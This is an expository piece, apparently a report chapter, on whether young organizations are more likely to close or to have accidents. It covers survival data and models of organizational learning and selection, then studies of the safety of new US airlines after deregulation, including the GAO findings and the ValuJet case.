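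Workplaces up to five years old were six to nine percentage points more likely to close in a given year than older ones. The gap was 5.1 points after the researchers allowed for size, industry, workforce, local unemployment and calendar year. Small size also increased the risk more for young workplaces, where having one to three employees rather than 20 to 49 added 12.4 points to the yearly risk of closing, compared with 8.2 points among older workplaces.

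The next table shows German and American figures by single year of age. The American hazards come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' yearly survival rates for private workplaces that opened in March 2013. The German column covers 2001 to 2006 and shows how much the yearly risk of closing at each age differs from the risk for workplaces more than 25 years old, after adjusting for size and the other factors.

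| Year of life | US: share still open at end | US: hazard | West Germany: risk compared with workplaces over 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 20.4% | +12.0 points |
| 2 | 68.9% | 13.4% | +6.4 |
| 3 | 61.4% | 10.9% | +3.8 |
| 4 | 55.3% | 9.9% | +2.3 |
| 5 | 50.6% | 8.5% | +1.5 |
| 6 | 46.7% | 7.7% | +0.5 |
| 7 | 42.8% | 8.4% | +0.1 |
| 8 | 39.9% | 6.8% | −0.3 |
| 9 | 37.6% | 5.8% | −0.6 |
| 10 | 34.7% | 7.7% | −0.6 |

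In both countries, the risk falls most steeply after the first year and more gently from then on. The German figures are the stronger evidence on age because the risk still falls with age after adjustment for current size, unlike in most of the 18 studies in the 1998 survey. Neither dataset can rule out a peak in risk in the middle of the first year.

The American hazard rose in the seventh and tenth years, which ended in March 2020 and March 2023. The second rise does not seem typical of ten-year-old workplaces, since the hazard for the 1994 cohort was only 5.9 percent in its tenth year. But survival follows a similar path whatever the year of birth, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Entrepreneurship and the U.S. Economy*.

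The early risk of closure varies a good deal by industry. In construction, 24 percent of the workplaces that opened in 2013 closed within a year, compared with 12.5 percent in agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting. By the tenth year the two industries were almost equal, with 5.4 percent of the remaining workplaces closing in construction and 5.1 percent in agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting.

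First-year survival also varies by place and year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that it has ranged from 71.4 percent, for workplaces born in the South Atlantic states in 2008, to 84.6 percent, for those born in the Pacific states in 2021. Even in the best case, 15.4 percent closed within a year, more than the national hazard for the 2013 cohort in any year after its first.

Early closures affect fewer people than these percentages might suggest. The Oregon Employment Department's *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments* reports that in March 2025, workplaces less than a year old made up 11 percent of private workplaces in the United States but employed only 3 percent of private-sector workers.

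The two countries' records differ on old age. In West Germany, the risk was lowest at ages 15 to 18, about 1.4 points below that of workplaces over 25. It then rose slowly, by only about a tenth as much as it had fallen earlier. Fackler and colleagues call this rise a liability of aging, but they could not tell whether the workplaces were deteriorating internally or falling behind a changing market.

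American workplaces show no clear rise in the risk of closing at older ages. Sherwood News (2025) reports, from the Bureau's data, that roughly one in five lasts twenty years and around 13 percent last thirty. That implies an average hazard of a little over 4 percent a year in the third decade, about the same as in the twentieth year of the 1994 cohort. But these figures don't adjust for size, and workplaces that last this long have usually grown. As in the credit union example, the lower risk that comes with size could be hiding an increase in risk with age.

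## Is age itself the cause?

Stinchcombe's explanation requires organizations to improve as their members learn their jobs and outsiders come to trust them. The German and American records show only that a shrinking share of the remaining workplaces closes each year. That share could fall for decades without any workplace becoming safer, if the weak ones closed first.

### Weak firms leave first

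Suppose 1,000 firms open on the same day. Half have a 5 percent chance of failing each year, the other half have a 40 percent chance, and these chances never change.

| Year | Sturdy firms at start | Fragile firms at start | Hazard of the whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 22.5% |
| 2 | 475 | 300 | 18.5% |
| 3 | 451 | 180 | 15.0% |
| 4 | 429 | 108 | 12.0% |
| 5 | 407 | 65 | 9.8% |

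By the fifth year the hazard is less than half its starting level, because fragile firms have dropped from 50 percent of the population to 14 percent. The hazard will keep falling towards 5 percent. To a researcher who can't tell the two kinds of firm apart, this decline looks like a liability of newness, even though the hazard for each kind is constant.

Unobserved heterogeneity means differences in robustness that the data do not record. Vaupel and Yashin (1985) describe its effect in groups of people, animals and machines in *Heterogeneity's ruses*. The members at highest risk tend to leave first, so the pattern for the group can look quite different from the pattern for any individual member.

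If each firm's hazard is constant, the population's hazard falls from one year to the next by v / (1 − m), where m and v are the mean and variance of the hazards among the firms still alive. In the first year of the example, m is 0.225 and v is 0.0306, so the population's hazard falls by about four percentage points. Because a variance can't be negative, fixed differences between firms can't make the population's hazard rise. They could explain the steady decline in the American figures but not the early rise that Brüderl and Schüßler found in Munich.

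The early removal of weak firms can also hide a rise in each firm's risk as it ages. If every firm's chance of failing in the example rose by one percentage point each year, the population's hazard would still fall over the next four years, from 22.5 percent to 19.5, 16.9, 14.9 and 13.6. It would start to rise only later, once few fragile firms were left.

### Size as a rival explanation

Researchers can at least observe a firm's size. Small organizations have less to fall back on. If all clients pay the same amount, losing one takes away half the income of a consultancy with two clients, but only a fortieth of the income of one with forty. This liability of smallness would make the hazard fall with age as survivors grew and small firms closed, even if age itself had no effect.

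Comparing firms of the same current size often reverses the apparent effect of age among old organizations. *Organizational Obsolescence, Drifting Tastes, and Age-Dependence in Organizational Life Chances* (Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos, 2015) suggests a reason. It treats an organization's risk of failure as depending on its organizational capital, the stock of money, goodwill and connections that protects it. If organizations with little capital fail early and also tend to be small, the survivors' average size and capital can rise even if every survivor is losing capital. Adjusting for size corrects for some of this effect, though only roughly.

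Adjusting for current size can also hide some of the benefit of age. A restaurant that learns to serve its customers well will probably grow. Comparing it with a newcomer of the same size leaves out any protection it gained by growing, even though the growth came from learning. A hazard that rises with age among firms of equal current size therefore doesn't show that getting older is harmful on the whole. Adjusting for size at founding avoids this error, since nothing a firm learns later can change its starting size, but starting size is a poor guide to how much capital a firm has ten years later.

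### Identical firms and accumulated luck

Firms need not differ at the start for the weak ones to leave first. In 1991 Daniel Levinthal proposed a model in which every firm begins with the same capital and nobody learns anything. *Perspective—Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* summarizes it in one equation:

capital(t) = capital(t−1) + random shock

The shocks stand for events such as a surge in demand or a competitor's new product. A firm fails when its capital falls to a lower limit, which we can set at zero.

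Suppose each firm starts with capital of 3, on a scale where the standard deviation of one year's luck is 1. If capital varies continuously, as in Levinthal's formal version, the hazard is 0.3 percent in the first year, because few firms lose that much so quickly. It rises to 3.1 percent in the second year and 5.5 percent in the fourth. By then, many of the firms that had a run of bad luck have failed, and the survivors have mostly had good luck and have capital well above zero. The hazard falls to 3.7 percent in the tenth year and 2.2 percent in the twentieth.

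In this model, luck alone produces a liability of adolescence. Firms come to differ only because their histories differ, and this heterogeneity, in Levinthal's words, "emerges stochastically over time". The model depends on luck accumulating instead of averaging out, which is plausible for money because a firm can keep the profit from a good year.

A larger endowment delays the peak in the hazard by more than the honeymoon argument suggests. In Levinthal's model without a trend, doubling the endowment makes the peak four times as late, rather than twice as late, and a quarter as high. With starting capital of 6, the hazard would peak at about 1.4 percent in the fourteenth year.

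Levinthal's model can also include a trend, called drift, which is the amount a firm gains or loses in an average period:

capital(t) = capital(t−1) + drift + random shock

While the drift stays constant, a firm's chance of failing next year depends on its capital, not its age. A two-year-old firm and a twenty-year-old firm that both have capital of 3 face the same risk. The hazard rises and then falls across the population because unlucky firms drop out. This pattern can't describe any one firm's expected path, because a firm's expected capital only rises if the drift is positive and only falls if it is negative.

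Le Mens and colleagues recount that Levinthal analyzed data on one set of real organizations with two models and got conflicting results. The Makeham model, which adds a constant to the Gompertz hazard curve, suggested a liability of newness, while the random walk model suggested a liability of aging. Under the random walk model, the typical organization was becoming more fragile even as the population's hazard fell.

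That result shows that the same set of closures can support opposite conclusions about what happens to individual firms, depending on the model. It doesn't prove that organizations fail to learn, because a model with constant drift rules out any improvement in a firm's performance from the start.

### Adding learning to the model

In 2011, Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos relaxed Levinthal's assumption by letting the drift rise with age as an organization's members learn. If two firms have equal capital, the older one then has a lower risk of failure because it performs better. This is much closer to Stinchcombe's idea.

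The table shows a firm that starts with capital of 3. Its drift, the average change in its capital per period, starts at −0.6 and rises by 0.3 each period. The hazard is the chance that a normally distributed shock with a standard deviation of 1 takes the firm's capital below zero in that period. The last column gives the hazard for a firm whose drift stays at −0.6.

| Period | Drift | Expected capital at end | Hazard | Hazard without learning |
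|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | 2.4 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 2 | −0.3 | 2.1 | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 0 | 2.1 | 1.8% | 11.5% |
| 4 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| 5 | +0.6 | 3.0 | 0.1% | 50.0% |

The firm in the table learns throughout, but its risk rises at first because it is still losing capital. The risk falls only once the firm's drift turns positive. If the firm had started with the capital of 2.1 and drift of +0.3 that it has at the start of the fourth period, its risk would have fallen from the beginning. Learning therefore produces a liability of newness in firms that start well and a liability of adolescence in firms that start badly and improve.

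These hazards assume the firm had average luck in every earlier period. In a real population, shocks would push firms above or below this path, and the unlucky ones would face much higher risks. An observed hazard therefore reflects both learning within firms and the removal of unlucky firms.

### Competition at founding

Whether an organization starts above or below the break-even point depends partly on its competitors. Le Mens and colleagues define an organization's fitness as its share of total appeal, A / (A + C), where A is the appeal of its own offer to its audience and C is the combined appeal of its competitors' offers. The audience may include customers, employees or government agencies. The organization gains capital when its fitness is above a threshold set by its costs and loses capital when its fitness is below it.

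A hypothetical new bakery needs 20 percent of the market to cover its costs, and its appeal rises from 1 to 3 as its staff learn. In a town where its rivals' combined appeal is 3, it starts with 25 percent of the market and gains capital from the start, so its hazard only falls. In a town where the rivals' appeal is 6, its share grows from 14 to 33 percent. It loses money at first and makes money later, so its hazard rises and then falls. In a town where the rivals' appeal is 15, its share never exceeds 17 percent. Its capital keeps shrinking and its hazard keeps rising, even though its bread improves as much as in the other two towns.

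Le Mens and colleagues therefore expect a liability of newness among firms founded with few local competitors, and a liability of adolescence among those founded with many. They propose comparing restaurants, brewpubs or garment shops that opened in places with more and fewer competitors. High costs should have a similar effect to strong competition. A firm that spends heavily on experiments pays for them long before they make its product more attractive, so it is more likely to start below its threshold.

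A bad start has lasting effects in this model because capital lost in the early years is still missing later. That could explain why, as Carroll and Hannan claim, organizations founded amid intense competition remain weaker at every age.

### American breweries and changing tastes

Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos fitted their model to 553 American microbreweries and 929 brewpubs, which sell beer where they brew it. Both showed a liability of adolescence. Measured in standard deviations of one period's luck, their estimated starting capital was about 5.7 and their estimated initial drift was about −3. Their performance then improved until they began to gain capital.

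The analysis allowed for unobserved heterogeneity, so it is stronger evidence for learning than an ordinary falling hazard. But capital and drift were inferred from when breweries closed, not measured directly from bank balances or brewers' skill. If the assumed learning curve is wrong, the estimates may attribute to learning an effect that has another cause.

The 2011 model also assumed that organizations keep getting better, which rules out a liability of obsolescence. Le Mens and colleagues later dropped this assumption. They represent an organization's offer as a point in a space of features, such as a beer's color, flavor and place of origin, and the audience's taste as a region in that space. An offer appeals to people only if it lies close to their taste. Tastes drift, and the maximum speed at which an organization can follow them declines as it ages.

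Suppose tastes move by one unit a year, and a new firm can shift its offer by four units a year but loses half of this ability every seven years. The firm can keep pace until it is fourteen years old. After that, its offer falls further behind each year, however well the firm does its work. In the model, an offer's actual appeal is its basic attractiveness multiplied by a fraction that rises as the organization gets better at reaching its audience. A brewpub might raise this fraction from 0.5 to 0.95 by perfecting its dark ale. But if the attractiveness of dark ale drops from 0.8 to 0.2 over the same period, the brewpub's actual appeal falls from 0.40 to 0.19.

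Le Mens and colleagues argue that an old firm can fall behind newcomers whose products suit current tastes, even if those products are no better than its own were at the start. Older explanations of obsolescence point to rivals with better products or methods, such as Toyota's advances in manufacturing, and Le Mens and colleagues accept that such rivals also matter. They expect little obsolescence among churches or bakeries in European cities, where tastes change slowly. In turbulent industries with high fixed costs, such as video games, obsolescence may set in before a firm becomes profitable, and the risk of failure would then rise from the beginning.

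To test for obsolescence they let the gains from learning shrink with age:

drift(t) = initial drift + (b + wt) · arctan(gt)

Here t is age, b and g determine how much and how fast the organization learns, and a negative w means that its performance eventually declines. For brewpubs, w was clearly negative. Their drift became positive after 3.9 years and negative again after 12.6 years, so the risk of failure rose, fell and then rose again. For microbreweries, the estimate of w was close to zero, and its standard error was too large to tell whether w was negative.

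The late turn among brewpubs is less certain than the early one. The brewpubs in the data operated mostly between 1980 and 1997, and one that reached age 12.6 by 1997 must have opened by about the middle of 1984. The estimate therefore depends on a small group of early brewpubs and on the assumed shape of the curve. Drinking habits changed a great deal in those years, which fits the theory, but nobody measured how well each pub's beer still matched its customers' tastes.

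### Strategies and designs

Andrew Henderson's study of the American personal computer industry distinguished firms that developed their own technology from those that bought components and engineering knowledge from suppliers and concentrated on sales. Most data on closures leave out this difference. According to Larsen's *Performance and Age of the Firm*, 649 firms entered the industry between 1975 and 1992. Those that developed their own technology needed more money and more specialized staff, and their products were often unreliable at first. They failed at a higher rate throughout the period.

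This could make the failure rate fall with age even if no firm learns anything. If one strategy is riskier at every age, the firms that follow it become a smaller share of the survivors each year, just as the fragile firms did in the first example. In the full study, published in 1999, Henderson concluded that the effect of age depends on a firm's strategy and that no single curve describes every firm in an industry.

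The riskier strategy may not have been a mistake, because firms that developed their own technology and lasted more than seven years were far more likely to be very profitable. According to Larsen's summary, Henderson's explanation is that these firms had established niches that competitors could not enter. Chance may also have contributed. *Perspective—Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* points out that when only firms above some level of performance survive, the survivors of a more variable group will look better on average than those of a less variable group, even if the two groups were equally good to begin with. This is because the worst results of a risky strategy disappear from the data and the best remain.

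An organization's age can also be a proxy for the age of its design. *Paradise Lost*, a study of American communes from 1609 to 1965, separates the two. A commune that opened in 1845 on a plan first used in 1825 was new, but its plan was twenty years old and outsiders may have become used to it. The study found strong evidence that communes benefited from maturing but were also harmed by internal decay as they aged. The age of the design also mattered because designs gained acceptance over time, though the evidence that they became obsolete was weaker.

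Separating an organization's age from the age of its type is useful because Stinchcombe combined problems of both kinds. A new restaurant has to train its staff but doesn't have to persuade the public that restaurants are a sensible idea, while the first commune of its type had to train its members and win acceptance for the idea. Separating the two ages does not, by itself, solve the problem of weak communes leaving first.

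### How to tell learning from early removal

The reasons firms fail don't settle whether age itself is the cause. Thornhill and Amit (2003), in *Learning About Failure*, analyzed the 339 Canadian bankruptcies and concluded that younger firms may fail because their managers lack managerial knowledge and financial skill, and older ones because they can't adapt to a changed environment. This pattern would appear if managers learn with experience, but also if they never learn and those who lack these skills bankrupt their firms within a few years, leaving the better managers behind.

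To separate these explanations, researchers need to measure each organization's performance repeatedly from its founding, including organizations that later closed. Suppose 100 new restaurants throw away an average of 12 percent of their food in their first month, and those still open three years later throw away 7 percent. If the survivors already threw away 7 percent in their first month, the average fell because more wasteful restaurants closed, whereas if the survivors started at 12 percent, it fell because they learned to waste less.

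Luck complicates even this comparison. Young firms have little capital, so those that survive tend to have had good luck, and their early results overstate their ability. Without any learning, their later results would on average be somewhat worse, so improvement among survivors is fairly good evidence of learning. But a researcher who selects only firms that have just had a terrible year will usually see them recover, because extreme bad luck seldom repeats, and may wrongly credit the recovery to experience.

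Yang and Aldrich partly address this question with monthly data that separate what founders had at the start from what they did later. If the hazard fell mainly because some ventures were sturdier from the outset, conditions at founding should predict survival well. Most of the founding conditions they measured did not, while later investment and organizing steps did, which favors an explanation based on what happens after founding. However, the survey could not measure every initial difference between ventures, such as how good the idea was.

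Rescuing randomly chosen firms would give a clearer answer. In the example of 1,000 firms, a government could pay to keep all of them open for the first year, including the 225 that would otherwise fail. If the firms have fixed differences, the hazard in the second year would again be 22.5 percent, not 18.5, because every fragile firm would still be there. Of the 225 rescued firms, 200 would be fragile, and 36 percent of the 225 would fail in the second year. If instead all firms started out alike and experience lowered each one's hazard from 22.5 to 18.5 percent, the rescued firms would be no more likely to fail than the rest, assuming that firms still learn while the government pays their bills.

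Under Levinthal's model, the rescue would work for a different reason. The firms that ran out of capital were as able as the others but unlucky, so a grant that restored their starting capital would give them the same prospects as a new firm, without any training. Vaupel and Yashin warn that assuming that a population's pattern holds for each individual can lead to the wrong policy when the policy works by changing individuals, as support for young firms is usually meant to do.

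Age can help predict failure even where it does not cause it. In the example of fixed differences, a lender who knows only a firm's age should still charge a first-year firm more than a fifth-year one, since their hazards are 22.5 and 9.8 percent. But a rule that only made firms wait, such as requiring three years in business before bidding for a public contract, would not make any of them stronger. It would exclude the firms that closed in the meantime, along with every sturdy firm under three years old.

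## Are new airlines less safe than established ones?

The conditions that make a young firm likely to close could also make it dangerous. Mechanics who are still working out their separate duties may miss a cracked part, and an airline with little cash has a reason to put off repairs. Moses and Savage (1988), in *Transportation Deregulation and Safety*, report that critics feared new airlines would have inexperienced managers, poorly paid and lower-quality staff, and old, poorly maintained planes.

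Customers may not notice if an airline skimps on safety. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* (Moses and Savage, 1990) points out that passengers can't observe how safe an airline is, and that crashes are too rare for them to judge by. Insurers usually base premiums on the whole industry's record rather than each airline's. An airline can therefore save money on maintenance for some time without losing business. One close to bankruptcy has the strongest motive to do this, since it may no longer exist when the consequences arrive.

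A new airline could also be safer than an old one. It may buy newer planes, its founders may supervise it closely, and it inherits no bad habits. It can hire pilots and mechanics trained elsewhere. In some economic models, firms choose a high level of safety to build a reputation.

New and established airlines can be compared in the United States, where the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 gave companies much more freedom to enter the industry, choose routes and set fares. Dozens of new airlines started flying, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to regulate safety.

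### Fatal crashes from 1979 to 1986

Barnett and Higgins (1989), in *Airline Safety*, compared the new jet airlines with the trunk airlines, the big carriers that had dominated domestic routes before 1978. They measured death risk per flight, which is the chance that a passenger who took one flight at random would die in an accident:

death risk per flight = (sum over all flights of the share of passengers killed) / (number of flights)

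A crash that kills everyone on board adds 1 to the sum, and one that kills half the passengers adds 0.5. From 1979 to 1986, the new entrants' death risk was twelve times that of the trunk airlines, a statistically significant difference. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, gives the underlying figures as 1 in 870,000 flights for entrants and 1 in 11.8 million for established airlines, which would make the ratio closer to fourteen. Sixteen of the 19 entrants had no passenger deaths, and the other three each had one fatal accident.

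The crashes appear in the master's thesis that preceded the article, Higgins (1987), also titled *Airline Safety*, which covers 17 entrants.

| Airline | Date | Passengers killed | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Florida | January 1982 | 70 of 74 | 0.95 |
| World Airways | January 1982 | 2 of 196 | 0.01 |
| Midwest Express | September 1985 | 31 of 31 | 1.00 |

The contributions add up to 1.96. The 17 airlines made 1.67 million flights, so their death risk was 1 in 855,000. The established airlines' risk was 1 in 10.6 million between 1977 and 1986.

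Higgins then asked how often chance alone would produce such a record. If major crashes strike independently and at a constant rate, their number follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k crashes) = λ^k · e^(−λ) / k!

At the established airlines' rate, the expected number of major crashes in 1.67 million flights, λ, is 1.67 / 10.6 = 0.158. The chance of none is 85.4 percent and the chance of exactly one is 13.5 percent, which leaves about 1.1 percent for two or more. The entrants had two, not counting the World Airways accident, in which nearly everyone survived, so if they were as safe as the established airlines, they were very unlucky.

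This is reasonable evidence that the entrants as a group were more dangerous, but it is weak evidence of how much more. For two major crashes, the 95 percent Poisson confidence interval is about 0.24 to 7.2. Dividing by the expected 0.158 crashes gives a risk between 1.5 and 46 times that of the established airlines. With one major crash fewer, the ratio would have been about six. Entrants as safe as the established airlines would have at least one such crash 15 percent of the time by chance, so most researchers would not call that result significant.

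The figure of twelve is also likely to be too high. A significant result required at least two major crashes, and two crashes in so few flights imply a ratio of about twelve. If entrants had really been twice as dangerous as established airlines, the test would have had only a 4 percent chance of producing a significant result, and the estimated ratio would then have been twelve or more.

The clean records of most entrants are equally weak evidence that those airlines were safe. People Express, the busiest of them, made 523,000 flights without a passenger death, but it would have had a 54 percent chance of doing so even at the entrants' average risk of 1 in 855,000.

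Two of the three airlines that had fatal crashes were new only to this kind of flying. Air Florida had operated within its home state before 1978, and Higgins included it because its traffic had grown more than fivefold, so rapid growth is as good an explanation for its crash as newness. World Airways had previously flown charters. Without these two, the new airlines had one fatal crash in about 1.45 million flights. At the established airlines' rate, there would be a 13 percent chance of at least one fatal crash in that many flights. Barnett and Higgins therefore give better evidence about airlines entering a new market than about newly founded organizations.

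Barnett and Higgins also concluded that the entrants had cut the recent progress in domestic jet safety by nearly half. This assumes that established airlines would have been just as safe without deregulation. McKenzie (1991), in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, objects that deregulation might have made them safer. His objection concerns deregulation's effect and would not change the safety gap between new and established airlines.

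Fatal crashes are now too rare to show whether new airlines are less safe than established ones. Czerwinski and Barnett (2006) found that differences in death risk between the airlines of rich countries are almost never statistically significant, and that even a lopsided distribution of crashes would seldom be significant. Barnett (2020) reports in *Aviation Safety* that air accidents killed eight of the more than four billion passengers who took scheduled flights in 2017. Researchers who want more data have to count less serious events.

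### Accidents of every kind

Official accident counts include any event that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the plane. The entrants of the 1980s looked much better by this measure. Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler found that 25 of them had a higher average accident rate than established airlines between 1982 and 1985, but the difference was not statistically significant. Entrants did about as well as established airlines in a national program of FAA inspections. They also reported fewer near midair collisions, though they may have been less diligent about reporting them.

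The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that new and established airlines were equally safe. Rose notes that accident rates varied enormously among the 25 entrants, which makes a real difference between the two groups hard to detect.

Kanafani and Keeler also found that new airlines devoted, if anything, a larger share of their resources to maintenance than the large established airlines did. This is evidence against the fear that new airlines would neglect their planes. It is weaker evidence that their planes were in better condition, because old planes need more repairs, and an airline that pays low wages will spend a larger share of its budget on maintenance even if it does no more maintenance than other airlines.

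Another study, by Evans, covered 105 airlines from the early 1970s to 1987. Rose calculates from its results that new airlines had 44 percent of the accident rate of comparable established ones. Evans suggested that regulators had scrutinized newly certified airlines more closely. A 1987 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives this some support. It said that the FAA had cut inspectors after deregulation and had concentrated on certifying new airlines instead of regularly inspecting existing ones. New airlines may therefore have been checked closely before their first flight but little afterwards.

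Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn's work suggests that the answer depends on which accidents one counts. For the years 1979 to 1985, they found no significant difference between the established trunk airlines and a broad group of other jet airlines on five of six measures, including total accidents and passenger injuries. But per million departures, the other airlines had 0.90 fatal accidents, compared with 0.22 for the trunk airlines, and 0.60 accidents that began with a pilot's error, compared with 0.16.

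Inexperience may matter most in the situations that cause fatal accidents. A passenger can break a leg in turbulence on any airline, but a safe takeoff in a snowstorm depends heavily on the crew's judgment. The entrants' higher rate of pilot error fits this explanation, and Rose thinks it might mean that their pilots had less experience or training. However, all three crashes on Higgins's list happened during the period Oster and Zorn studied, so their fatal accident rate doesn't independently confirm the twelvefold gap.

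### The first five years

The best evidence on young airlines, as opposed to older ones entering a new market, comes from GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996). It compared airlines in their first five years of operation with older ones, using all scheduled domestic carriers that reported data from 1990 to 1994. Of the 79 new airlines, 29 were large, which mostly meant that they flew planes with more than 30 seats. The other 50 were commuter airlines, which flew smaller planes.

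Besides accidents, GAO counted incidents, which are less serious events that could affect safety, such as engine malfunctions. It also counted enforcement actions, which the FAA starts when it suspects an airline has broken the rules. All rates in the table are per 100,000 departures.

| | New large | Established large | New commuter | Established commuter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departures | 0.30 million | 33.5 million | 1.87 million | 16.9 million |
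| Accidents | 1.35 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Incidents | 11.5 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Enforcement actions | 64.3 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 6.2 |

Overall, new airlines had 0.60 accidents per 100,000 departures and established ones had 0.36. Much of this gap exists because commuter airlines made 86 percent of the new airlines' flights but only a third of the established airlines' flights, and commuter airlines had more accidents per departure even among established carriers. If each type of new airline had matched the accident rate of its established counterpart, the new airlines would have had 9.5 accidents. They had 13, and chance would produce at least that many about 16 percent of the time.

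The gap for large airlines is more striking, but it is based on only four accidents. At the accident rate of established large airlines, the new ones would have been expected to have 0.9 accidents. Under a Poisson distribution, the chance of four or more is about 1.3 percent, close to Higgins's figure for the 1980s. Among commuter airlines, which flew most of the new airlines' flights, new and established carriers had nearly the same accident rate.

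The US Department of Transportation objected that the new airlines' numbers were too small to support such comparisons. GAO agreed that rates based on few departures can fluctuate widely, but replied that it had counted every event, not just a sample. A complete count doesn't remove the problem, because such a rate can still be high or low by chance, just as a fair coin can land heads three times in four tosses.

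Incidents are much more common than accidents, so chance affects the comparison less. The new airlines had 176, while the expected number, after the same adjustment for type of airline, was about 123. But airlines report many incidents themselves, and some report more faithfully than others. More than half of the new airlines had no incidents, and 42 percent faced no enforcement action. GAO warned that its results did not mean new airlines were unsafe.

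New airlines' incident rate did not start high and then fall, according to GAO's figures for each year of operation in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Report Says Lapses in Oversight of New Airlines Illustrate “Long-standing Problems”* (1997).

| Year of operation | Incidents | Incidents per 100,000 departures | Enforcement actions per 100,000 departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 5.4 | 16.1 |
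| 2 | 42 | 9.5 | 26.1 |
| 3 | 58 | 10.8 | 16.2 |
| 4 | 33 | 8.4 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 31 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Established airlines | 2,703 | 5.4 | 7.3 |

In their first year, the new airlines had incidents at the same rate as the established ones. Their rate had doubled by the third year, then fallen almost to its first-year level by the fifth. This pattern looks more like a liability of adolescence than a liability of newness, although it describes incidents rather than closures.

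FAA officials told GAO that they had not known of the pattern. They suggested that the airlines' fleets had grown faster than the airlines could train staff and maintain planes. That would explain why the trouble came after the first year, since a first-year airline may have only a few planes and its founders can keep an eye on each of them. GAO added that shaky finances and outsourced maintenance, which can weaken an airline's control over the work, were also possible causes.

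The rate may fall in later years because airlines improved or because the worst ones stopped flying before their fifth year. A falling death rate has the same two possible explanations. The rows of the table also describe largely different companies, because GAO did not follow one group of airlines over time. An airline founded in 1986 appears only in its fifth year, and one founded in 1994 only in its first.

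### How closely inspectors watched

The FAA's national guidelines did not tell inspectors to treat new airlines differently, but local offices inspected new large airlines about three times as often as established ones (once every 20 departures, compared with once every 66). They inspected new and established commuter airlines about equally often.

Inspectors who look more often find more violations. New large airlines faced eight times as many enforcement actions per departure as established ones, but only about 2.6 times as many per inspection. This adjustment is rough, because some enforcement actions begin with a report from an employee or an air traffic controller rather than an inspection. Still, it suggests that closer inspection could account for much of the eightfold gap.

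GAO's main criticism was that inspectors did not focus on the airlines with the most problems. Among the 17 new large airlines that accounted for 85 percent of the group's incidents and enforcement actions, some were inspected once every two departures and others only once every 66. Some airlines with no recorded problems had more inspections than average. FAA officials said that some new airlines, especially commuter airlines, flew to airports far from their inspectors' offices.

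Through 1994, the low-fare airline ValuJet had an incident rate 40 percent above the average for new large airlines. But inspectors visited it only about a third as often as the average for that group, which was roughly the rate for an established airline.

ValuJet had started flying in October 1993 with two planes, and about two years later it had 47. In October 1994, a detailed inspection found 35 violations. ValuJet had flown one plane more than 140 times with a leaking hydraulic line and another with broken locks on its cargo doors. It was fined $8,500 for these two violations, the most serious of the 35. A second detailed inspection, in September 1995, found 58 violations, including unapproved maintenance procedures. The airline also had no program for continually checking its own maintenance, a routine that a company needs more as it grows.

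The FAA put ValuJet under special scrutiny in February 1996 and had listed 130 findings by May 6. Five days later, a ValuJet plane crashed, killing all 110 people on board. In June the airline agreed to stop flying, and the FAA cited maintenance deficiencies throughout the company. ValuJet resumed limited service on September 30 with a much smaller fleet.

The crash happened in ValuJet's third year, the age at which GAO had found the highest incident rate. GAO's data end in 1994, so they don't include the crash. The list of violations shows that ValuJet's maintenance system had not kept up with its growing fleet, and that the FAA knew of serious problems for a year and a half before the crash. The list doesn't establish what caused the crash, and one airline can't show that growth makes others dangerous.

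In September 1996, an FAA review recommended closer supervision of new airlines for at least their first five years. According to GAO, the FAA then set up a national team to help local offices examine new airlines before certification and during their first year.

### Financial strain as a rival explanation

A new airline often loses money, so what looks like an effect of inexperience could come from a shortage of cash. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether low profits precede accidents, using data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Her measure of profit was the operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and taxes. She used the previous year's margin, because an accident can itself reduce the profits of the year in which it happens. In simplified form, her model is:

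expected accidents = departures × exp(b × last year's margin + other factors)

The other factors include the average length of flights, the airline's accumulated experience, and whether it flew in Alaska, where accidents were far more common. A negative b means airlines have fewer accidents after profitable years. In the basic model, Rose estimated b at −0.97, with a standard error of 0.54. By that estimate, an airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher would have about 7 percent fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42.

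Rose found that an airline tended to have more accidents after years when its profits were below its own long-run average, which supports the idea that financial strain affects safety. Comparing each airline with its own average removes any lasting difference in the quality of management, which might otherwise explain why more profitable airlines are safer. The effect was larger and more precisely estimated than without this adjustment.

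The effect seemed strongest at the smaller airlines in the sample, though the accident data were too sparse to confirm the difference. The difference was clear in data on incidents from 1981 to 1986. One extra percentage point of margin went with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents at small airlines, while the largest airlines reported more incidents when profits were higher. Small airlines may have more freedom to vary what they spend on safety, or less access to loans when money is short. This matters for comparing new and established airlines because most entrants were small.

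There is also evidence against a simple link between profitability and safety. *Safety, profitability and the load factor for airlines in the USA* found some evidence that profitability affects accidents and deaths, but no such effect in tests that looked only at profitability and safety.

Even if Rose's estimates are right, financial strain could hardly explain a twelvefold difference in death risk. Her estimate of b for fatal accidents at small airlines is −6.0, though it is very imprecise. At that value, a twelvefold difference would require a margin about 42 percentage points lower. Financial strain could more easily explain the smaller gap in incidents. Her estimates for small airlines imply that a margin between 8 and 17 points lower would double the incident rate, and a struggling young airline's margin could well be that much lower.

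After accounting for profits, Rose also found that airlines with more experience, measured by miles flown since their founding, had fewer fatal accidents and fewer incidents. Experience had no clear effect on total accidents. The comparison between entrants and established airlines shows the same pattern. But miles flown reflect size as well as age, since a large airline can fly as many miles in a year as a small one does in ten.

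## Do new trucking firms and other new employers have more accidents?

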